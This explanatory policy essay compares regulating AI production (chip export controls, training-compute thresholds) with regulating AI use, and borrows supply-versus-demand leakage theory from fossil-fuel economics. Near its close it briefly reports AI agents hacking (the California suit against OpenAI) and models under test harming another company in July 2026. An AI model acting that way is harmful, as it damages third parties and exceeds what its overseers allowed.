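# Should AI risk policy constrain the production of models or their uses?

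## What is the difference between regulating AI's production and its use?

Governments that want to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate how AI models are made or how people use them. Production controls restrict or set conditions on the making of models, including the chips and computing power that go into them. Use rules govern who may use a finished model, for what purposes and with which safeguards. Production controls include the United States' requirement that chip sellers obtain a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to China, and California's requirement that the largest AI companies publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Use rules include the European Union's ban on AI that reads employees' emotions, and the duties that EU law will place on employers who use AI to screen job applicants.

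Economists would call much of the harm at issue an externality, meaning that it falls on people who took no part in the transaction that caused it. Suppose a criminal pays for access to a model and uses it to break into a hospital's records. The company gets its fee and the criminal gets the data, but the patients bear the loss. Neither the company nor the criminal has much reason to take that loss into account, which is the usual case for government to intervene. Government must still choose whether to regulate the production of models or their use. Climate policy has faced a similar choice for decades, since a government can restrict the extraction of coal, oil and gas or the burning of them.

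### From the chip factory to the user

Producing an AI model starts with chips. Nvidia, the leading American seller of AI chips, designs them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, an analysis on an online forum, TSMC was meeting only a third of the demand for its most advanced output, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200 chips in stock in January 2026.

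The next stage is the data centre, which houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with power and cooling. Its owner may be an AI company, a cloud provider or a specialist firm that rents out computing power, or compute. People measure compute in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations. Customers can use the chips remotely from another continent. Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, as McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

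An upstream developer owns or rents that compute and trains the model on it. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds of training then shape how it answers and acts. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Current laws set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. An H200 running at about 40 per cent of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 and three days to reach 10^25. Few companies can afford training on this scale. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs".

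Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. It requires chips too, so a rule that keeps chips out of a country limits both the production and use of models there.

The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor requests and close accounts. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download, copy and modify the open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. A downstream developer might then turn the model into a product, such as a program that ranks job applications. An employer that uses this program in its own hiring is a deployer, the recruiter who operates it is the user, and the applicants it ranks have no contract with any of them.

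### What the law requires at each step

Each of these actors is a possible enforcement point, an actor or place in the supply chain where officials check compliance with a rule. The table sorts the main rules by the step they apply to and gives their status as of 5 December 2026.

| Step | Rule | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | US export controls | Type of chip, destination, buyer's headquarters | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
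| Training and release | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any such model, with more duties above 10^25 operations | In force |
| Training and release | California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| Training and release | New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted, applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Release | US executive order of June 2026 | Classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary |
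| Product and use | EU bans, including nudification apps | The practice itself, whatever the model's size | In force |
| Product and use | EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Field of use, such as hiring or credit | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 |

Of the American rules in the table, only the chip controls let an official refuse permission in advance. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May. Since January the office has judged applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors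 Exported to China* (2026), the applicant must show that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent tester in the United States has checked the product. The text of the rule in the Federal Register also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.

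In November the office turned to rented compute. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the new rule as a restriction on supplying data centres in the embargoed countries, while McQue says it closes the remote-access loophole. The statement of purpose that Johnson quotes supports McQue's account, because it concerns companies from those countries that train models on American chips. The new requirement that data centres investigate who owns or controls their customers also supports it. The rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a raised risk that buyers will pass chips on. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

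Rules on training usually apply once the number of operations used to train a model passes a threshold, though experts dispute whether that is the right thing to count. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell downstream developers what they need to know to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the Act has lighter terms for some open-weight models. Above the threshold, the provider must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review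 reports that the amending law of July 2026, which postponed other parts of the Act, left them in place.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the framework, developers must explain how they secure the weights of unreleased models and govern their own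 internal use of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. The maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold.

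New York's RAISE Act now copies much of this, including the term "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The New York Department of Financial Services will enforce it and has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither state requires developers to get official approval before a training run.

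The federal government has no comparable binding rule for developers. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme. A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Under section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the details in August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

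The EU has passed a lot of law on how AI is used, but only some of it is in force so far. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. One of them bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It covers selling such a system as well as using it, so it binds both the software company and the employer. Bans on nudification apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, and on AI systems for creating child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the date.

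The EU AI Act's broadest rules on use, its duties for high-risk uses, will apply to AI in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design their systems for human oversight. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to supervise. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not yet have any of these duties under the Act.

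Ordinary law covers many harmful uses of AI without mentioning it. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* distinguishes use-level regulation, which sets rules for each anticipated use of AI, from conduct-level regulation, which prohibits acts such as fraud whatever tool is used. The essay favours conduct-level regulation and criticises the emotion ban, arguing that it makes little sense to forbid ChatGPT to guess someone's mood from their face when a person may lawfully do so. The example seems weaker than it looks, since software can score every worker's face all day and no supervisor could. Still, conduct law adds no paperwork for honest users, and the June order relies on it by directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The weakness of conduct law is that prosecutors mostly act after the harm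 has occurred.

### Release conditions and liability

Some rules fit neither definition cleanly. A release condition binds the upstream developer after training and before the public can use the model. New York's Act will contain a mild one, requiring a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it. Senate negotiators' September 2026 draft contains a much stronger one, which would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws.

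Like a production control, a release condition requires officials to deal with only a handful of companies and one event per model. But the model already exists by then, so thieves can steal its weights and its developer can use it internally. Release is the last point at which anyone can stop an open-weight model, whereas a developer that sells access through its own servers can still withdraw the model later.

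In-house work blurs the line further, because AI companies use models to build models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a proposed pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that generates further improvements, would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. The agent is performing inference, but its work produces a better model. A rule on such work sets conditions on how models are made, so it is a production control even though it directly regulates a use. Lorica considers it practical, at least in principle, to require tests of internal models before they help develop their successors. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public deployment first, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's training systems.

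Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, can act on either production or use, depending on who pays. If courts make the developer pay, it has reason to train more cautiously or hold a model back, which is close to the effect of a production control. If the employer or hospital using the model pays, liability works more like a use rule. Lorica doubts that courts can easily separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company deploying it, and notes that insurers have little historical data for pricing the risk. California is already testing developer liability in court. Johnson has reported that the state is suing OpenAI over hacking by its AI agents.

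### Comparing the points of control

The policy question is whether limits on production or limits on use achieve a given reduction in harm with less administrative expense and fewer lost benefits, and which are harder to evade. Limits on training prevent beneficial uses of the restricted models along with harmful ones. Rules on use preserve more of the benefits but apply to many more people. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose thesis the Hyperdimensional essay disputes, argued that rules based on use or risk often end up much broader in scope than rules aimed at the technology itself.

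People can escape a rule's effect in two ways, evasion and leakage. Evasion means breaking a rule that applies, or arranging matters to fall outside its wording, as companies did when they rented chips they could not import. Leakage is the share of a rule's effect that is lost because the restricted activity increases where the rule does not apply, as when a training run moves abroad. Either can change which of two rules prevents harm at a lower cost. Suppose a use rule costs $10 billion a year and would prevent 50 units of harm without escape, while a production control costs $12 billion and would prevent 40. Without escape, the use rule is cheaper, at $200 million a unit against $300 million. But if the use rule loses two fifths of its effect and the production control loses a tenth, they prevent 30 and 36 units, and each costs about $333 million a unit. If the use rule lost slightly more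 than two fifths, it would be the more expensive of the two per unit.

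## What does climate economics say about limiting supply or demand?

Most of the theory of leakage comes from the economics of coal, oil and gas. Governments can limit demand for these fuels, for example with a petrol tax or a fuel economy standard for cars. They can also limit supply, for example with a tax on each barrel extracted or a ban on new oil fields. They have mostly limited demand. Since the early 1990s, some economists, many of them in Norway, have argued that countries acting without the rest of the world should usually limit both.

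### When every country takes part

Apart from changes in storage, the world burns as much oil as it extracts, so a worldwide cap on extraction cuts emissions by as much as an equal cap on consumption.

Taxes work the same way. Suppose oil sells at $80 a barrel and the world uses 100 million barrels a day. Producers change their output by 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent change in the price they receive, in the same direction. Consumers change their use by 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent change in the price they pay, in the opposite direction. Economists call these responses the elasticities of supply (S = 0.6) and demand (D = 0.4, written as a positive number).

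Now every government taxes extraction at $10 a barrel. The market price rises to $86. Producers keep $76 after tax, 5 per cent less than before, so they cut output by 3 per cent. Consumers pay 7.5 per cent more and cut their use by 3 per cent, and the market balances at 97 million barrels. If governments tax consumption instead, the market price falls to $76, consumers pay $86 including the tax, and the world again uses 97 million barrels.

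Hoel (1994) states in *Efficient Climate Policy in the Presence of Free Riders* that if all countries join a climate agreement, policies on supply and policies on demand have identical economic consequences. Oil-producing countries would collect an extraction tax, though, while oil-consuming countries would collect a consumption tax, so governments would have to share the revenue to make the two equivalent for each country as well as for the world.

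### When some countries stay out

When some countries agree to tax fossil fuels, countries outside the agreement undo part of the cut in emissions, because their people still buy and sell at the market price without the tax. A tax on extraction raises that price, so outside producers drill more, while a tax on consumption lowers it, so outside consumers burn more.

How much they undo depends on the two elasticities. Suppose a coalition of countries extracts one barrel less. At the old price the world is now a barrel short, so the price rises until the shortage disappears. If the world uses Q barrels and the price rises by a fraction r, other producers add S × Q × r barrels and consumers give up D × Q × r. Together these must fill the gap:

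S × Q × r + D × Q × r = 1, so r = 1 / [Q × (S + D)]

Substituting r into each term shows that other producers add S/(S + D) of a barrel, which is the leakage, and that world consumption falls by D/(S + D) of a barrel.

If the coalition instead uses one barrel less, supply exceeds demand by one barrel and the price falls by the same fraction r. Consumers elsewhere use D/(S + D) of that barrel, which is now the leakage, and producers cut output by the remaining S/(S + D).

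| Coalition's action | World price | Leakage (barrels) | Fall in world use (barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts one barrel less | Rises | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Uses one barrel less | Falls | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Does both | Unchanged | 0 | 1.0 |

When the coalition does both, the upward and downward pushes on the price cancel, and outsiders have no reason to change what they do.

The derivation assumes a small cut and a single world price. It also requires long-run elasticities, because drivers take years to replace their cars and oil companies take years to open new fields. If the coalition fixes its own extraction and use, only outsiders respond to the price change, so the amounts they extract and use matter as well as their elasticities. For example, if outsiders extract 30 million barrels a day and use 50 million, their supply response is proportional to 0.6 × 30 = 18 and their demand response to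 0.4 × 50 = 20. A supply cut then leaks 18/38, or 47 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under the simple formula. Leakage from a supply cut is lower when the coalition includes more of the world's producers.

### How large is leakage?

Economists cannot observe leakage directly, so they calculate it from estimated elasticities. If a well in New Mexico closes and a company abroad pumps more oil in response, no record connects the two events.

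*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) collects 21 estimates of the elasticity of demand for crude oil, which average 0.33, and nine of the elasticity of supply, which average 0.42. At these averages, other producers would replace 0.42/(0.42 + 0.33), or 56 per cent, of a cut in supply.

The effect on emissions also depends on which oil is cut and which replaces it, because some oil is dirtier. Extracting, refining, shipping and burning an average barrel emits the equivalent of about 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with about 650 for a barrel from the Canadian oil sands. Prest and colleagues simulated closures using data on 586 fields that produce two thirds of the world's oil. In each run they drew a pair of elasticities, a field to close and a field to replace it, with 10,000 runs for each of 153 combinations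 of closed and replacement oil. In these simulations, cutting a barrel of production typically lowered world emissions by 40 to 50 per cent of what that barrel would have caused. The reduction was 220 kilograms for an average barrel and 350 for one from the oil sands, or 280 if other oil sands replaced it.

Emissions fell in 98.68 per cent of the runs, but this mostly confirms the formula's assumption that consumers respond to price. Under that assumption, leakage stays below 100 per cent, so emissions can rise only when the replacement oil is much dirtier than the oil it replaces. No number of runs could correct an error shared by the nine supply estimates. The assumption is sound, though. Prest and colleagues point out that other producers would replace every barrel left in the ground only if consumers ignored the price entirely or supply were so elastic that the price never moved. American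 advocates of more drilling have long argued that such full replacement would happen.

Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, reports that most estimates of leakage from demand-side policies lie between 5 and 25 per cent, though some are higher. One study of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound 37 countries to emission targets, estimated leakage at 22 per cent if the United States took part and 28 per cent if it did not. Another study, which allowed firms to open and close plants over the long term, found that leakage could reach 130 per cent, meaning that the policy would raise world emissions.

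Using the same elasticities as before, 0.42 and 0.33, a cut in the demand for oil leaks 44 per cent, 12 percentage points less than the 56 per cent for a cut in supply. The range of 5 to 25 per cent does not show that demand policies leak far less, because it describes the carbon dioxide emissions of whole groups of countries, while the 56 per cent describes one barrel of oil.

*Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) argues that policy analysts apply a double standard to limits on supply and demand. When they assess limits on drilling on land owned by the US government, they usually stress that other regions would produce more. When they assess fuel economy standards, they typically leave out the extra fuel that people elsewhere would burn. The inconsistency matters because fuel from federal land and waters accounts for emissions equal to about 24 per cent of the annual US total.

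Prest recommends cutting supply and demand together, barrel for barrel, and calls the result a synergy, but in the simple arithmetic above the gains only add up. Cutting a barrel of supply gains 0.4, cutting a barrel of demand gains 0.6, and doing both gains exactly 1.0. The most obvious reason to combine them is cost. Closing an oil field that barely breaks even loses almost nothing, and neither does skipping a drive that was barely worth the petrol, but each further barrel costs more to give up. A country that cuts only supply or only demand therefore ends up making expensive cuts on that side while cheaper ones are still available on the other.

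### Dividing the tax between extraction and use

The case for limiting both supply and demand goes back to Bohm (1993), in *Incomplete international cooperation to reduce CO2 emissions*. When only some countries cut their fuel use, the world price falls, which encourages other countries to burn more. Bohm considered having the countries that cut their use also buy or lease fuel deposits to hold back supply. Bohm showed that this combination beats cutting demand alone under a fairly wide range of circumstances, even though it looks prohibitively expensive because the countries pay twice.

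A year later, Hoel worked out the best mix of taxes for a group of cooperating countries when the rest of the world acts purely in its own interest. Leaving trade aside, the group should tax consumption at the harm a barrel does multiplied by the share of a consumption cut that is not lost to leakage, and tax extraction by the same rule. If a barrel does $10 of harm and those shares are 0.6 for consumption and 0.4 for extraction, the taxes should be $6 and $4. The two taxes always add up to the full harm. If the group extracts as much as it consumes and has the same elasticities as everyone else, these rates also leave the world price at $80, so there is no leakage.

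A coalition that imports oil gains when the price falls, so it has a selfish reason to tax consumption more and extraction less. If that reason is worth $5 a barrel, the consumption tax becomes $11 and the extraction tax becomes minus $1, which is a subsidy for drilling. Hoel found that when the cooperating countries see little harm in emissions, importers may do best to subsidise extraction and exporters to subsidise consumption. When they see enough harm, both taxes are positive. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) reports a 1995 calculation by Golombek and colleagues that the OECD countries, a net importer of oil as a group, should subsidise their own oil production. The $5 is a gain for the coalition at its suppliers' expense and does nothing for the climate, so the "optimal" mix of taxes depends partly on whose interests the formula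 includes.

### Buying deposits and leaving them in the ground

When a coalition of countries cuts its fossil fuel supply, producers elsewhere offset part of the cut by opening deposits that become profitable when the price rises a little. Harstad proposed that the coalition buy those deposits and conserve them.

Harstad's model has three stages. Countries trade the rights to fuel deposits, a coalition of countries then sets its taxes or quotas, and the fuel price is then set in the market. The coalition acts as a single country and is the only one to take the harm from emissions into account. The other countries have no climate policy and take the fuel price as given. Some deposits cost more to extract than others, and pairs of countries trade deposits until no pair could gain from another trade.

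Suppose a foreign deposit costs $84 a barrel to extract and oil sells at $86. Its owner would earn $2 a barrel, while burning the oil would do the coalition $10 of harm per barrel. Any payment between $2 and $10 a barrel leaves both sides better off, so the coalition buys the deposit to keep the oil in the ground. The same holds for every foreign deposit with costs between $76 and $86. Once the coalition has bought them all, foreign owners hold only cheap deposits, which they would extract anyway, and very expensive ones, which nobody would extract. A slightly higher price then brings no new foreign oil to market, so the outsiders' S is zero and a supply cut causes no leakage.

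The coalition can now limit its own extraction and drop its consumption tax. Consumers everywhere pay $86, and the world burns the same amount as it would under a $10 tax in every country. Harstad proved that every equilibrium of the deposit market produces this efficient outcome. The higher price outside the coalition also gives outsiders the right incentive to invest in renewable energy, in which they would otherwise invest too little.

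The proof assumes that countries keep trading deposits until no mutually beneficial deals remain. In equilibrium, every country extracts exactly as much fuel as it uses, so none can improve its terms of trade by moving the fuel price. The result requires only that the coalition's own imports and exports balance, but many coalitions would not meet even that condition. Harstad also shows that a single purchase can leave the world worse off because it raises the price for other importers, and that an importing country may refuse to sell a deposit for the same reason. A coalition that buys a few deposits and then stops is therefore not guaranteed to reach the efficient result.

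Fæhn and colleagues also list unequal information, incomplete contracts and failed bargaining as obstacles. A deposit's owner knows more than the buyer about what extraction would cost, and might demand payment for leaving alone a field it never intended to open. The contract would also have to bind governments that take office decades later. Harstad notes, however, that countries already auction and license extraction rights to foreign companies, and that leasing a deposit could be enough. There are also precedents for paying a country to conserve territory. In 1987 Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation spent $100,000 on Bolivian debt with a face value of $650,000, and in return Bolivia protected nearly four million acres of forest and grassland.

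Recruiting producers into the coalition is another way to make outside supply less responsive. Weisbach and Kortum conclude that a coalition chosen with this in mind could do without border adjustments, which are taxes on the emissions from making imported goods.

### What should Norway do?

Norway extracts about 2 per cent of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3 per cent. It taxes its own drivers heavily, but it had not considered limiting extraction to protect the climate when Fæhn and colleagues wrote their paper. They asked how Norway could cut global emissions by 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2020 at the least cost, without buying anything abroad.

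On the demand side, the study used a model of the whole Norwegian economy to estimate the cost of burning less fuel, mostly in transport. On the supply side, it used production and cost data from nine oil fields that were in or near decline between 2009 and 2011 to calculate the profit Norway would lose by closing them early at an oil price of $84.50. It set the long-run elasticity of world oil demand at 0.5 and used the same figure for the elasticity of supply from producers outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The main case assumes that OPEC adjusts its output to maximise its income.

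A tonne of carbon dioxide saved by using less fuel in Norway reduced global emissions by 0.68 tonnes, while a tonne saved by extracting less oil reduced them by only 0.35 tonnes. This was mainly because other oil producers replaced about 0.55 tonnes of it. The higher oil price also led some consumers to switch to coal and gas, which offset roughly another 0.09 tonnes. Judged by this leakage alone, limiting demand is almost twice as effective. Yet in the cheapest plan, two thirds of the global reduction came from extracting less oil, because closing an ageing field sacrifices little profit while further cuts in transport are expensive. Meeting the whole target by cutting demand would more than double the cost.

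The comparison divides the cost of a cut by the share that remains after leakage. At the time, Norway taxed petrol at $66 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Since 0.68 of each tonne cut remains after leakage, Norwegians were paying about $98 per tonne of global reduction. Fæhn and colleagues calculate that a country willing to pay this much should also tax its oil production at about $14 a barrel. Reaching the 5 million tonnes would require a production tax of about $50 a barrel.

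These results move a good deal with the elasticities and with OPEC's behaviour:

| Assumption about the oil market | Share of the reduction from extracting less |
|---|---|
| Main case | 66% |
| Supply twice as elastic as demand | 25% |
| Demand twice as elastic as supply | 90% |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 87% |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | 0% |

In the averages that Prest and colleagues later collected, supply is about 1.3 times as elastic as demand. That is closer to the main case than to the case in which only a quarter of the reduction comes from supply. The finding that Norway should make much of its reduction on the supply side therefore probably holds, though the share would be somewhat less than two thirds. OPEC's response is the bigger unknown. Holtsmark's *Supply-side climate policy in Norway* cites work by Böhringer, Rosendahl and Schneider in which OPEC's response to European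 climate policy can be large enough to change the results.

Acting on the estimate too boldly is also risky, because the cost curve came from only nine fields and a tax of $50 a barrel would apply to the entire industry. Fæhn and colleagues considered a deliberately extreme case in which the tax made half of Norway's oil production unprofitable and the country lost $17 billion, compared with $1.1 billion in their main estimate. They suggest that the government could combine a smaller tax with more caution about opening new areas to exploration.

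### A treaty on supply

Several of these economists extended the argument from single countries to a treaty. In *The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (2019), Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues proposed an agreement among fuel-producing countries to complement the Paris Agreement, in which each country pledges to limit emissions within its own borders. Rich producers would start by halting exploration in places such as the Arctic, then invite all producers to pledge to leave some reserves untouched and to cap annual extraction from the rest.

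Their first reason for a treaty limiting fuel supply is that it would reduce leakage. They add that investors who expect expensive fuel will put more money into low-carbon technology, which makes later cuts cheaper even in countries that don't sign. Producers might also object less because the treaty would raise the price of the fuel they still sell, and it should be easier to monitor because there are few large producers.

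Their most original argument is that the treaty would insure against the failure of the Paris Agreement. If the agreement succeeds, demand for fuel will be low and many deposits will be unprofitable to open anyway, so a promise to leave them closed will cost producers little. If it fails, demand and prices will be high, and the promise will cost producers much more but prevent emissions that would otherwise have occurred.

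Producers would be most tempted to break their promise just when the world most needed them to keep it. Asheim and colleagues also overstate one point when they write that relying on demand policy alone would be cost-efficient only if consumers outside the coalition did not respond to prices. They rightly call that condition unrealistic, but the Norwegian calculations contain another exception, since supply cuts achieve nothing if OPEC replaces every missing barrel to hold the price steady.

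No world government can force a country to stay in a climate treaty, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying. *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* (Asheim and Harstad, 2026) finds that policies on supply and demand are perfect substitutes in an ideal world but complement each other when countries can free-ride. A treaty that limits only demand lowers the price of fuel, which increases what a defecting country gains from trade.

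To see why, suppose nearly every country in the oil market with the $10 tax has joined the treaty. If members tax only consumption, the market price is $76. A country that leaves escapes the tax and buys oil for $4 less than the $80 it would have paid without the treaty. If members tax only extraction, the market price is $86, and an oil-producing country that leaves can sell its oil untaxed for $6 more than it would have received without the treaty. If members charge $6 on consumption and $4 on extraction, the price stays at $80. A country that leaves still escapes the taxes, but it buys and sells oil at the same price as it would without the treaty.

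Asheim and Harstad conclude that the strongest and most robust self-enforcing treaty needs the right balance of limits on supply and limits on demand. This conclusion holds even when all countries are alike, and differences between countries strengthen it.

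## How far does AI resemble a fossil fuel?

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes capping the compute that developers may use for high-stakes training runs and letting them trade permits under the cap, much as European firms trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written by an energy-policy researcher and published in *Resources*, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because its risks are also global and perhaps irreversible but could arrive within years.

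Neither comparison shows that the economics of leakage applies to AI. That theory relies on the facts that a barrel of oil burns only once, that most of its harm comes from the burning, and that its carbon content is nearly fixed. It also relies on deposits running down and on the fact that burning more oil never repairs the damage. AI differs from fuel in all these ways, though chips differ less than models do.

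### Copies and chips

Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, a model's weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Once people have downloaded the file, taking down the original does not stop them from sharing it, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the copy problem. Before release, a handful of companies control the weights of frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an open release permanently ends that control.

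Chips are more like fuel, because two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Chips are also hard to produce quickly. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

These facts change the elasticity of supply, S, and therefore the leakage. Leakage is S/(S + D) for a cut in supply and D/(S + D) for a cut in demand, where D is the elasticity of demand. The oil figures below are the averages of published estimates from the previous section. For illustration, the other two rows keep the same D but assume a low S and a very high S.

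| Good | S | D | Leakage from a supply cut | Leakage from a demand cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 0.42 | 0.33 | 56% | 44% |
| AI chips, short run | 0.1 | 0.33 | 23% | 77% |
| Released weights | 20 | 0.33 | 98% | 2% |

If a coalition withholds chips, other manufacturers can replace only a few of them for some years. If it just buys fewer chips, the price falls and other buyers take most of the ones it gave up. Deleting some copies of a model's released weights achieves nothing, because anyone can make more. But people who stop using the model don't free up anything for others, so a rule restricting use causes hardly any leakage through prices, though evasion may still be widespread.

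Scarce chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, but this restrains mass use much more than it restrains a single criminal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

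Unlike a barrel of oil, a chip also lasts for years. An hour of a chip's time is more like a barrel, and owners can move those hours between tasks. Google estimated that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. A company with that split could increase its training capacity by half, without buying a chip, by moving a third of its inference capacity to training. The supply of training compute is therefore more elastic than the supply of chips, and limits on training alone leak more than the table suggests.

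For oil, leakage falls as the coalition comes to include more of the world's producers. Copying also makes this result less reassuring for AI, because a single outsider that trains a model and publishes the weights can supply everyone. Leakage then depends on how far the best open-weight developer outside the coalition lags behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These lags may understate the delay from a production control, because some followers learn from the leaders' models and would probably take longer to reach the same level if the leaders stopped.

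*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* instead compares AI to uranium, which governments have tracked from mine to enrichment plant for decades. In this comparison, chips correspond to centrifuges and training to enrichment. The paper acknowledges that the comparison fails in some respects. A country that steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, but a thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. Chips are also harder for border guards to detect because they aren't radioactive.

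### From harmless to catastrophic uses

Barrels of oil cause fairly similar emissions. Even one from the Canadian oil sands causes only about a quarter more than average. The harm from AI depends more on how it is used, since the same answer from the same model might help a hospital close a security hole or help a thief get through it. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm."

Christoph's remedy is to weight the permits by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Unlike a plain cap, this would reward careful developers. But the hospital's request would still need as many permits per unit of compute as the thief's, since both go to the same developer.

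Such large differences in harm can matter more than leakage. Suppose that an average hour of chip time does 1 unit of harm and an hour of hacking does 100. If a use rule stops an hour of hacking, that hour is freed, and at the 77 per cent leakage in the table, 0.77 of it goes to average work elsewhere. Harm still falls by more than 99 units. A chip control that removes one average hour leaks only 23 per cent, but it reduces harm by just 0.77 units. The hour it removes may not be average, because a chip control raises the price of compute and the customers who drop out are those who value it least, while a profitable fraudster would keep paying.

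The calculation assumes that an ordinary customer takes over the freed chip time. If the hacker switches to another provider, the rule achieves nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that restrictions on access would similarly move demand from channels that auditors can inspect to offshore and illicit ones, unless governments also offered affordable, monitored alternatives. Even then, it predicts that the people most determined to avoid oversight would move.

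A corrective tax should equal the harm done by one more unit of the taxed good. Albrecht, an economist who opposes taxing compute, argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that one more unit of compute may on balance benefit outsiders, partly because developers learn from each other's work. If so, governments should subsidise compute rather than tax it. But this argument concerns the average unit, and a few uses may do most of the damage. A government could therefore subsidise compute in general and still ban particular uses of it.

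*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers very large models whose harms are too diffuse to trace to a single deployment. For those models, a charge on the developer looks more like a carbon tax, and a rule on uses would have few specific uses to restrict.

### Harm before release

Drilling for oil pollutes, but burning it releases most of the carbon. In July 2026, by contrast, AI models did serious harm to another company while their developer was still testing them.

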